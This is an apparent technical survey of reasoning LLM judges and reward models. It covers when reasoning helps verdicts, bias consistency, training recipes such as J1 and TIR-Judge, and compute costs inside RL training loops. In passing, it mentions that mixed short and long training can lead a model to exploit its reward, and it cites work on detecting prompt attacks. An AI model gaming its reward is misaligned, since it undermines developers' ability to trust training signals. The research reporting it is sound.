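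Reasoning seems to add much less computation here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3-4B used about six times as many tokens with reasoning as without, but the two teams used different measures. Jayarao and colleagues counted all the arithmetic, including the work of reading the prompt and both responses, which the model must do in either mode. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens, and their ratio also varied with the material. It was 11.2 on the general instructions of Magpie Ultra and 3.4 on WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts.

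Safety is the only category in which another method clearly beat reasoning. With a rubric, Qwen3-4B reached 95.3% accuracy on safety, compared with 87.7% with reasoning, and the 1.7B model showed the same pattern. The rubrics described what a correct refusal contains, and penalised both hedging and refusing harmless requests. They probably helped because a safety verdict depends on a policy somebody has chosen, which a judge can't deduce by thinking for longer. However, Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, so a general-purpose rubric might help less. On the related task of detecting attacks hidden in prompts, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that a small reasoning budget improved none of the Gemini, Claude and GPT models it tested.

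### When reasoning helps, is redundant or harms

Zhang and colleagues examined individual verdicts and describe three patterns, each with an example.

Reasoning helps when the judge must check the steps of a solution. One JudgeBench problem required Legendre's formula to count the factors of 7 in 50 factorial. There are eight, because there are seven multiples of 7 up to 50 and one of them, 49, contributes a second factor. One response missed that extra factor, but the non-reasoning judge still chose it, praising its more detailed explanation. The reasoning judge did the calculation and chose the correct response.

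A judge doesn't need to reason when the better answer is obvious. In one pair of responses from RM-Bench, one said that iron oxide makes Mars red and the other said copper oxide. The model chose the iron oxide response both with and without reasoning, but took longer with reasoning.

Reasoning can lead a judge astray when it brings in irrelevant considerations. On one multiple-choice question from the knowledge part of JudgeBench, the non-reasoning judge chose the right response because that response was more detailed and settled on a single option, as the user had requested. The reasoning judge considered which arm an examiner should test and whether a 128 or 256 Hz tuning fork is better for testing vibration sense. It decided that a different option was correct and chose the wrong response.

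The last example is less clear than the other two. The non-reasoning judge favoured the more detailed response, as it had in the factorial problem, and this time that happened to be the right choice. The reasoning judge tried to answer the question and got it wrong. Its mistake seems to reflect a lack of medical knowledge at least as much as overthinking, which would fit R1's weak score on the same part of JudgeBench. Three selected cases can't show how common each pattern is.

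There is better evidence that reasoning sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. With the Llama pair, a router that chose a mode for each comparison reached 80.9% accuracy, one percentage point more than reasoning every time. The router could do better only if the non-reasoning judge was right about some comparisons that the reasoning judge got wrong.

### When the judge already has the answer

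*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding about mathematics. Small models judged whether a solution was correct, with either 10 tokens for an immediate verdict or 8,192 tokens for a reasoned one. In mathematics, the immediate verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways, usually by 2 to 7 points on a data set. Across the study's eight data sets, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 89.0% to 87.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of more than 5 points for the same model.

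The most likely explanation is that Laddha and colleagues gave the judge the reference answer. A judge with the answer only needs to check whether the solution ends with the same number, and ten tokens are enough for that. The prompts probably added to the effect. For immediate verdicts, Laddha and colleagues told the judge to look only at the final answer, while for the others they asked it to reason step by step. The correct label depended only on the final answer, so a judge that rejected a solution with a faulty step but a correct answer would be marked wrong.

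The results of Jayarao and colleagues fit this account. Giving the non-reasoning Qwen3-4B a reference answer provided a little under half of the gain from reasoning in mathematics and code, and a little over half in hard chat. This suggests that reasoning helps a judge partly by producing an answer to compare the responses with, so it is less necessary when the judge already has a reliable one.

This does not explain all of the results in *SLMJury*. On general tasks, 8 of the 13 judges did better with reasoning, even though they had reference answers there too. On WinoGrande, where the task is to decide what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4 to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues suggest that such questions are harder to settle in ten tokens, but they don't show why the questions would be hard for a judge that has the answer.

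They also asked judges to rate 80 conversations from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn tasks, and compared the ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model and the most accurate judge of correctness, came ninth, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further to reason, came first with 0.57. Reasoning may therefore also help models judge open-ended quality, but the two models have different weights, the sample is small, and the reference ratings came from other language models.

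### Resistance to bias

A judge's verdict should not change when the responses swap places, or when someone adds an irrelevant remark about one of them. Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with several such changes and measured consistency, the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 83.4 | 91.3 |
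| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Naming the supposed source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Mentioning a demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Making the worse response longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Reasoning improved every average, but the gains varied by category. When the responses swapped places, reasoning raised consistency by 20 points in mathematics and code but not at all in ordinary chat. When the source was named, the reasoning judge was slightly less consistent than the non-reasoning one in chat and hard chat. Much of the improvement may therefore come from solving the problem, since a judge that has found the right answer is less likely to change its verdict. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate if it makes the same mistake every time.

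*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a less favourable result for claimed majorities. When an incorrect answer was attributed to majority opinion, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply on human-preference data. The reasoning models resisted bias about as well as ordinary models on such data, and better on factual questions. R1's written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then turned to the majority's supposed view and gradually built a case for it, so reasoning can end up justifying a biased verdict. The study compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but its results agree with Jayarao and colleagues' finding that protection against bias is strongest where there is a fact to check.

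### How much reasoning is worth having

Reasoning can also vary in length. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely Qwen3 judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. The experiment used gpt-oss-120b as its gold-standard judge, treating its verdicts as correct. The prompts covered a wide range of general instructions. The results below are for Qwen3-8B choosing between two responses.

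| Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8 | 85.0 | +5.2 |
| After fine-tuning on the gold-standard judge's verdicts | 90.0 | 94.8 | +4.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the gain in agreement from reasoning is close to the 5.7 points that Zhang and colleagues found for the same model on different data. Fine-tuning without reasoning improved agreement by 10 points, about twice as much as reasoning without fine-tuning. The two gains are largely additive, and reasoning removed almost half of the disagreements that remained after fine-tuning.

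However, the reasoning judge had an advantage in the fine-tuned comparison. It learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its verdicts, and then had a round of reinforcement learning, while the non-reasoning judge learned from the verdicts alone. Part of the 4.8 points may therefore come from better training data.

Most of the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues used pointwise judges with a scale from 0 to 9. For these they measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

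alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement score, multiplied by 100, is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed only slightly. A non-reasoning Qwen3-14B rose from 41.7 to 87.8, while the best reasoning judge, which had eight billion parameters, scored 89.3. The 8B reasoning judge reached only 86.0 when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the gold-standard judge's reasoning to imitate.

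The team varied the length of reasoning by training three versions of Qwen3-8B on reasoning that gpt-oss-120b generated at low, medium and high effort.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement (alpha × 100) | Gain per 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | – |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | 3.9 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | 0.4 |

The first 157 extra tokens added 6.1 points and the next 781 added 3.4, so the gain per token was about a ninth as large in the second step. Each step made the reasoning nearly five times as long, and the gain per doubling of length fell from 2.8 points to 1.5. The first step removed 30% of the disagreement, and the second removed 24% of what remained. Three data points are too few to establish a curve, and the low-effort judge also had about a quarter less training data, which may exaggerate the first gain.

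On a fixed test, a larger judge that answers at once can be a better choice than a smaller one that reasons briefly. The fine-tuned 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard more often than the 8B judge that wrote 200 tokens of reasoning. However, Liu, Yu and colleagues warn that these agreement figures poorly predict what happens when a policy trains on the judges' scores.

A model may also skip reasoning even when its reasoning mode is on. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B often did so, and it was the only model in the pointwise tests that did not generally do better with the mode on.

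A different kind of task gives a similar result. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, asked judges to estimate, after each action in a text-based environment, how close an agent was to its goal. The environments included household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The error measure depends on the correlation ρ between estimated and true progress:

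error = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The error is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.71 for no correlation. Reasoning reduced Qwen3-14B's average error from 0.424 to 0.349, with the largest improvement in the science experiments. For gpt-oss-20b, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium only reduced the error from 0.324 to 0.322.

Shen and colleagues also trained small reward models on one environment at a time, so theirs is one of the few experiments to test both reasoning and unfamiliar material. The reward models' error averaged 0.29 in the environment they had trained on and 0.60 in the other four. Qwen3-14B, which was not trained on any of the five, had an error well below 0.60 even with reasoning off. Most of its advantage on unfamiliar environments therefore came from something other than reasoning, possibly its size, since the reward models had only 1.5 billion parameters. A reward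 model of that size trained on all five environments had an error of 0.28, lower than Qwen3-14B's with or without reasoning.

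## Smaller judges trained to reason

Developers can also train a small judge on preference data and let it reason before each verdict. Such judges help to explain why DeepSeek-R1 beat the reward model that Xu, Lu and colleagues trained. That model is much smaller than R1, doesn't reason and learned from preference data. The small judges reason, as R1 does, but they share the reward model's small size and type of training data. If training on preference data makes a scorer narrow, these judges should do badly on unfamiliar material even though they reason.

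### The training recipe

Most of these judges are themselves trained with reinforcement learning. The method needs pairs of responses in which the better one is known, but nobody has to write the reasoning. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, describes a typical version.

1. The developers build the pairs. J1 used 22,000. For 5,000 mathematics prompts, the worse response is one with a wrong answer. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a language model altered the prompt slightly and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response.
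2. The judge reads a prompt with both responses and writes several evaluations (five in J1), each consisting of reasoning and a verdict.
3. A simple program gives an evaluation 1 point if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. The update makes the text of above-average evaluations more likely, including the reasoning.

If three of the five verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.6, so the right evaluations score 0.4 above the average and the wrong ones 0.6 below. If all five are right, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from that pair. The judge therefore learns only from pairs it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

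The reward depends only on the verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful check. Over many pairs, careful checks lead to the correct verdict more often. After training, J1 tended to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses against it.

Four other teams published variations of this recipe: *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025), *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces TIR-Judge.

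| Judge | Starting models | Training pairs | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 22,000 | Right verdict |
| Reward Reasoning Models (RRM) | Qwen 7B and 32B, already trained on R1's outputs | 420,000 | Right verdict (+1, otherwise −1) |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | 100,000, with scores from GPT-4 | Right order, scores close to GPT-4's, correct format |
| Think-J | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B | About 9,800 for the 32B model | Right verdict, correct format, right strength of preference |
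| TIR-Judge | Qwen3 4B and 8B | 26,000 | Right verdict, with working code and correct format |

Think-J starts with a short phase of imitation. Huang and colleagues selected 707 difficult and varied pairs, had R1 write the reasoning for them, and fine-tuned the judge on the results. This raised Llama 3 8B's RewardBench score from 68.8% to 76.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 84.1%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation phase reached 80.8%.

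Training can also reduce the influence of response order. J1 trains on every pair in both orders, and a stricter version rewards the judge only if it is right in both. The stricter version raised the 8B model's score on JudgeBench, which also requires a correct verdict in both orders, from 42.0 to 45.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1 on the same pairs. It scores each response separately and is rewarded if the better response gets the higher score. Order cannot affect these scores, which helps on JudgeBench, where the pointwise 8B model reached 57.7%. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, it was right on 53.8%, compared with 59.2% for the pairwise model tested in a single order.

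### J1 and R1 on the same benchmarks

Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with R1 on six test sets. They also included a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. This model reasons but has no special training as a judge.

| Test set | Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | J1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
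| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench (both orders) | 48.6 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval (both orders) | 52.2 | 54.6 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

R1 leads on every benchmark except RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that R1 is better on verifiable tasks and J1 on non-verifiable ones. They base the claim about J1 on two RewardBench categories. J1 scored 90.1% on hard chat, against 83.6% for R1, and 91.9% on safety, against 86.4%. But R1 also leads on PPE Preference, which consists of 10,200 human choices and is therefore the most direct test of non-verifiable judgement in the table. On that benchmark, J1 barely improves on the model it started from.

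The training data probably explains part of the hard-chat result. The worse response in a hard-chat pair often answers a slightly different request, and Whitehouse and colleagues built 17,000 of their training pairs the same way. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in this category rose from 46.1% to 80.3% after J1's training. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained from the same model on the same pairs by a different method, reached 84.0%. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench accuracy to choose the final version of J1, which favours J1 on that benchmark. The gain in the safety category is harder to explain, since they used no dedicated safety data.

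The larger model shows a similar effect in mathematics. J1 70B gained 12.9 points over its starting model on the mathematics part of PPE Correctness, and between 4.7 and 6.9 points on the other four parts. The 8B model instead gained most on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro.

J1 leads the other reasoning Llama by under 2 points on both PPE sets and on RM-Bench, but by 14 to 15 points on the two sets that require a correct verdict in both orders of the responses. Much of the benefit of training a reasoning model as a judge may therefore be greater consistency when the order is swapped.

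### Claims to have overtaken R1

Guo and colleagues measured R1 at 84.9% on RewardBench, well below the 91.2% of their 32B judge. Whitehouse and colleagues measured R1 at 90.6%, and Xu, Lu and colleagues at 92.3%. R1's scores differ by more than 7 points across these papers, presumably because of different prompts and settings, so the smaller judge's lead is unreliable. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons with human labels, the two judges score almost the same, at 78.8% and 78.7%.

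The abstract of *JudgeLRM* reports that the 7B model beats R1 by 2.79 points in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The paper's results on PandaLM give 75.05 for JudgeLRM and 72.48 for R1, a difference of 2.57. R1 agrees with the human labels slightly more often, at 78.67% compared with 78.28% for JudgeLRM.

Ties explain the disagreement between the two measures. PandaLM allows three outcomes, and the F1 score appears to weight them equally, so ties count for a third of the score although they make up only about a tenth of the set. When Chen, Hu and colleagues left ties out, F1 was 83.47 for JudgeLRM and 83.38 for R1. JudgeLRM therefore seems better than R1 at recognising ties but not at picking winners. Matching R1 with seven billion parameters is still impressive, but PandaLM is not a demanding test. Its responses come from early models such as LLaMA-7B and OPT-7B, and many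 of their faults are obvious.

Huang and colleagues' 32B model scored 90.5% on RewardBench, about the same as R1, and 79.8% on RM-Bench, where R1 scores more than 88%. The R1 scores come from other teams' tests, as Huang and colleagues didn't test R1 as a judge.

### Reasoning compared with other uses of the same data

Guo and colleagues also trained judges, called DirectJudge, that give their verdict immediately. DirectJudge has the same starting models and training data as the RRMs, so comparing the two isolates the effect of reasoning better than any comparison with R1.

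| Test set | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| RewardBench: safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| **RewardBench: average** | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| PandaLM | 70.3 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

Reasoning adds 7 to 11 points in mathematics and code. In the other RewardBench categories, the losses outweigh the gains at both sizes. The larger judge lost 4 points in hard chat, and the smaller one lost almost 5 in safety. Untrained Qwen3-4B gained almost 19 points from reasoning in hard chat, so training may give a judge that answers immediately some of the benefit that an untrained judge gets from reasoning. The average gain is smaller at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues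 similarly conclude that reasoning helps larger judges less, although in their tests the 8B model gained slightly more than the 4B one.

The advantage of reasoning seems larger when the test data differ from the training data. Chen, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to imitate GPT-4's judgements, giving scores first and then an explanation, and compared them with JudgeLRM. On test data from the same source as the training data, JudgeLRM agreed with the labels more often, by 0.1 points for the 3B model and 1.7 for the 7B model. On PandaLM, which comes from a different source and has human labels, the gaps were 7.1 and 4.7 points. This suggests that a judge that learns to reason generalises better than one that learns to imitate scores. However, F1 shows the same pattern only for the 7B models. The judges also differ in training method as well as in whether they reason before giving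 a verdict, so the advantage may not come from reasoning alone.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also report that JudgeLRM's lead over imitation was largest in subject areas where more comparisons required reasoning. But they had only five areas, and they used a language model to rate how much reasoning each comparison needed. In one published example, that model accepted x = 2 as a solution of x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, whose only real solution is 4.

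Huang and colleagues compared Think-J with Bradley–Terry reward models built on the same base models and data. Think-J scored 0.2 to 8.0 points higher on RewardBench across two base models and two data sets. With Llama 3 8B, however, the reward model scored 10 to 14 points higher in the mathematics and code category, so reasoning does not always help there. Reasoning helped overall, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the base model.

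Poor labels made a bigger difference. Huang and colleagues divided the preference data set HH-RLHF into four groups by quality, using another reward model to estimate how clearly the preferred response was better. They trained Think-J and the reward model on each group separately. The reward model matched or beat Think-J on the two better groups. On the two worse ones its accuracy dropped sharply, even below chance, while Think-J stayed fairly stable. Bad labels may harm a reasoning judge less because it can fit a wrong label only by producing an argument for the wrong verdict, whereas a reward model can use any feature that separates the responses.

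### Letting the judge run code

Some checks are hard to do by reasoning in text, however long the reasoning is. In one example, a user asks for a letter in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B counted by reading and found 23 in one response and 20 in the other, then preferred the second, giving as its reason that it contained more. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second response was not entirely in capitals, so it chose the first.

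TIR-Judge alternates between reasoning, writing code and reading the result until it reaches a verdict. Its reward is

reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean),

where "correct" is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. "Clean" is 1 if the format is correct and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. A right verdict with faulty code thus earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. On safety and general-helpfulness prompts, the judge gets full reward only if it does not use code.

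Access to code helped little without this training. It raised the accuracy of the untrained Qwen3 models on PPE Correctness by less than half a point, and lowered the 8B model's accuracy on IFBench, a test of instruction following, from 61.3% to 52.5%. After training, the 4B and 8B judges reached 76.3% and 75.7% on PPE Correctness, close to R1's 76.5%.

The 8B judge's gains differ greatly between the parts of PPE Correctness.

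| Part of PPE Correctness | Qwen3-8B, untrained | TIR-Judge 8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 58.4 | 80.8 | +22.4 |
| MATH | 80.2 | 94.0 | +13.8 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 57.8 | 68.8 | +11.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (14 fields of knowledge) | 73.8 | 76.6 | +2.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 57.3 | 58.5 | +1.2 |

The judge improved on tasks where a program can check the answer, and hardly at all on tasks that need knowledge. The training data included mathematics problems and instructions that a program can verify, so code is not the only cause. Xu, Chen and colleagues removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words with a benchmark, but this left in similar types of task. They therefore trained another version on the same data without code. That version was less accurate on reasoning and instruction following, and slightly more accurate on the chat and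 safety parts of RM-Bench.

The 4B judge's gain is less informative. Before training, it chose correctly on only 35% of the GPQA pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable verdict, so part of its gain may come from learning to finish its answers properly.

### Training for shorter reasoning

Judges trained this way can write less than R1, which commonly uses a thousand or more tokens. Without any penalty for length, most of the 8B pairwise versions of J1 settled at around 500 tokens per judgement, and the pointwise version at 300 to 400.

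Encouraging longer reasoning gave no clear benefit. Chen, Hu and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty of 1 for reaching the maximum length. Agreement on PandaLM stayed at 78.28%, but F1 fell from 75.05 to 71.34. Huang and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Guo and colleagues, however, made their judges more accurate by raising the limit on reasoning tokens. These findings are compatible because a low limit cuts off a judge that has learned to reason at length, while a judge trained to be brief can learn to finish within the limit.

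A common way to shorten a model's reasoning is to subtract a length penalty from its reward. Pan and colleagues describe versions that reduce the permitted length during training or penalise length more on easy prompts than on hard ones. These methods were developed for training models to solve problems, but they can also apply to judges. Easy pairs become useful for training again because the shorter of two correct evaluations now earns a higher reward. With a hypothetical penalty of 0.1 per 500 tokens, correct verdicts after 500 and 1,500 tokens would earn 0.9 and 0.7.

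The penalty for extra tokens must be small, because an immediate verdict is often right. Suppose a right verdict scores 1 point and reasoning raises accuracy from 82% to 88%, roughly the gain that Zhang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning then adds only 0.06 points to the average reward, and if the penalty is larger than this, the judge gets a higher reward by not reasoning. A larger penalty on easy pairs partly avoids this problem, because reasoning adds least there.

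Xu, Chen and colleagues select their training examples instead of using a penalty. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the judge writes four evaluations of each comparison. The researchers discard those with wrong verdicts or errors and keep one of the rest, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest calls to the code tool. They fine-tune the original model on this selection and start another round. The resulting judges also ran more efficiently than the text-only reasoning judges they were compared with.

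Two judges learn to skip reasoning on some inputs. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) trains on separate short and long examples, then uses reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness and conciseness. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) first trains a model to give a verdict as its first token, using the Bradley–Terry loss. A second stage adds a trigger word to the prompt and uses GRPO to teach the model to reason when the word is present. The stages are separate because training on one-token and very long outputs together can make the model collapse into one kind of behaviour or exploit the reward.

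### Training, reasoning or size

The following results come from the papers on J1, Think-J and TIR-Judge. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, untrained Qwen3-8B lost accuracy when it could run code.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 87.0 | 77.9 | 65.5 | 61.3 |
| TIR-Judge 8B | 89.1 | 83.7 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| RRM 32B | 91.2 | 85.4 | 75.3 | 60.8 |
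| Think-J 32B | 90.5 | 79.8 | – | – |
| J1 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 90.6 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 68.0 |

Judges do not do better simply because they are untrained. TIR-Judge beats the untrained version of the same model on all four benchmarks, and both sizes of J1 beat their starting models on all six of its test sets. If preference training inevitably made judges worse at unfamiliar material, some of these scores should have fallen.

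However, narrow training limits a judge. When Xu, Chen and colleagues trained TIR-Judge only on chat or only on reasoning tasks, it transferred poorly to other tasks. The RRM has a similar weakness, nearly matching R1 on PPE Correctness but trailing it by 7 points on IFBench, where it does no better than untrained Qwen3-8B. Its 420,000 training pairs evidently didn't prepare it for every kind of judgement. R1's broad training may protect it from such gaps, which supports a weaker version of Xu, Lu and colleagues' claim.

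Size also matters. Llama 3.3 70B, with no training as a judge, beats J1 8B on four of the six test sets, including PPE Correctness (65.7% to 59.2%). The larger Llama is also slightly newer, so size may not account for the whole difference. J1 8B wins on RM-Bench (73.4% to 69.5%), probably because reasoning especially helps with that benchmark's mathematics and code.

The main remaining weakness of small judges seems to be knowledge. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several responses, TIR-Judge 8B scores higher than Claude Opus 4 in mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but lower on factuality (64.8% to 82.7%). Parameter count is only a rough guide to a judge's ability, though. Qwen3.5-27B, without training as a judge, scored 89.8% on RM-Bench, higher than R1 or any trained judge in the table.

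## What a judgement costs inside a training loop

A reasoning judge writes hundreds of tokens or more per judgement, while a scalar reward model writes none. In training, writing these tokens moderately increases the computation each judgement needs and greatly increases the time it takes.

### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

A language model that reads a text can process all the tokens at once, because the whole text exists before it starts. A scalar reward model only reads, so it needs a single pass through the network.

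A judge reads in the same way, but then it has to generate its judgement one token at a time, because each token is part of the input for the next. A judgement of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 passes, one after another. The judge stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each pass handles only one new token.

A common rule of thumb gives the arithmetic:

operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens.

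The 2 represents one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Only active parameters count, because some large models use only a small part of their network for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The rule leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which is small for texts of a few thousand tokens.

Suppose that a prompt and two responses come to 1,500 tokens in total.

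| Scorer | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations | Passes in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 8 billion parameters | 1,500 | 0 | 24 trillion | 1 |
| Reasoning judge, 8 billion parameters | 1,500 | 1,000 | 40 trillion | 1,000 |
| Reasoning judge, 37 billion active parameters | 1,500 | 1,000 | 185 trillion | 1,000 |

For a judge with eight billion parameters, reasoning increases the number of operations by only two-thirds. Jayarao and colleagues measured a similar ratio, 1.8, between Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and with it off. A judge of R1's size needs 7.7 times as many operations as the reward model, mostly because it is larger.

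The delay grows much more than the number of operations, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token it writes. An Nvidia A100, a widely used GPU, can carry out at most 312 trillion operations and fetch about two trillion bytes per second. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 billion bytes at the usual precision. Reading the 1,500 tokens takes at least 0.08 seconds, limited by the speed of arithmetic. Writing each token takes at least 0.008 seconds, limited by the speed of memory, so writing 1,000 takes at least 8 seconds. The small judge needs 1.7 times as many operations as the reward model but takes about a hundred times as long.

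The chip does very little arithmetic each time it fetches the model's weights, so it can generate many judgements in parallel from the same fetch. A hundred judgements take longer than one, but far less than a hundred times as long. This greatly reduces the GPU time per judgement, but no single judgement finishes sooner. Adding GPUs also mainly raises the number of judgements per minute, although splitting one model across several GPUs does shorten each pass.

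### Timings with a hosted judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues timed their reward model on two benchmarks, then timed the same benchmarks with every pair sent to R1. The reward model ran on four A100s. R1 ran on an outside provider's computers, which accepted at most 200 requests per minute. The last column gives the minimum time to judge all the pairs under this limit.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Reward model | Every pair sent to R1 | Ratio | Minimum under the cap |
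|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 107 s | 1,113 s | 10.4 | 896 s |
| RM-Bench | 11,943 | 518 s | 5,642 s | 10.9 | 3,583 s |

The provider's cap on requests alone accounts for 80% of R1's time on RewardBench and 64% on RM-Bench. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects how many requests the provider allowed, compared with what four GPUs could do, rather than how fast R1 can judge.

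The reward model's own speed is more informative. It processed every pair in both orders, so each GPU ran 12 to 14 passes per second, or one every 0.07 to 0.09 seconds, which is roughly the best-case estimate above.

Xu and colleagues trained on 19,456 prompts with four rollouts each, which gives 116,736 pairs. If R1 had judged every pair during training, the judgements would have taken 9.7 hours at 200 requests per minute. Training ran for 76 updates, so each update would have waited nearly eight minutes for its 1,536 judgements. They never tried this, and sent at most 18% of pairs to the judge in their experiments.

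During training, the reward model ran on two GPUs and also processed each pair in both orders. At its benchmark speed, it would need 2.3 to 2.8 hours for all the pairs. R1 would therefore take about four times as long, even under the cap. Ten hours of judging is a long time for a small experiment, but it is feasible.

These hours don't include the hardware that ran the hosted model, R1, which takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Xu and colleagues ran the rest of training on eight A100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so R1 would not have fitted on them even with nothing else running. The team could use it only by paying a provider that already hosted it.

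### A judge that scores every rollout

Liu, Yu and colleagues used a reasoning judge to score every rollout in the training loop. Their judges were much smaller than R1, with four or eight billion parameters in the main experiments. They limited reasoning judges to eight billion parameters because of the cost of training and running them, but used non-reasoning judges with up to 14 billion.

Four servers with eight A100s each trained the policy, and another four ran the judge. A run of 1,200 updates took about 120 hours, or six minutes per update. The run used about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. The even split is unsurprising, since the policies wrote at most 2,048 tokens per response and the eight-billion-parameter judge wrote nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each one. The team notes that a reasoning judge can take at least as much compute as the policy it scores.

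The run by Liu, Yu and colleagues required many more judgements than the one by Xu and colleagues. Its reported batch size was 1,024, with eight rollouts per prompt. The judge scored 1.2 million responses if the batch size counts rollouts, or 9.8 million if it counts prompts. Even the lower number is about ten times the 117,000 pairs in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Training the judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 3,840 for judging in a single policy run. The judge was first trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, which took about 10 hours per epoch on eight GPUs and worked best with two or three epochs. Reinforcement learning then took about 20 hours per 100 updates on 32 GPUs, with the best results after 100 to 200 updates. A zero-shot judge needs no training, but it can easily use more compute overall if a developer has to use a larger model to get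 the same accuracy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a policy with a judge that compared responses in pairs. On the same hardware, training took roughly six times as long as with a judge that assessed responses one by one. At that rate, 1,200 updates would take about a month, and the team gave up plans for larger experiments of this kind.

### How comparisons multiply

The slowdown comes from the number of pairs. K rollouts for a prompt form K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements.

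| Rollouts per prompt | One by one | All pairs | All pairs, both orders | Circle, or fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 16 |

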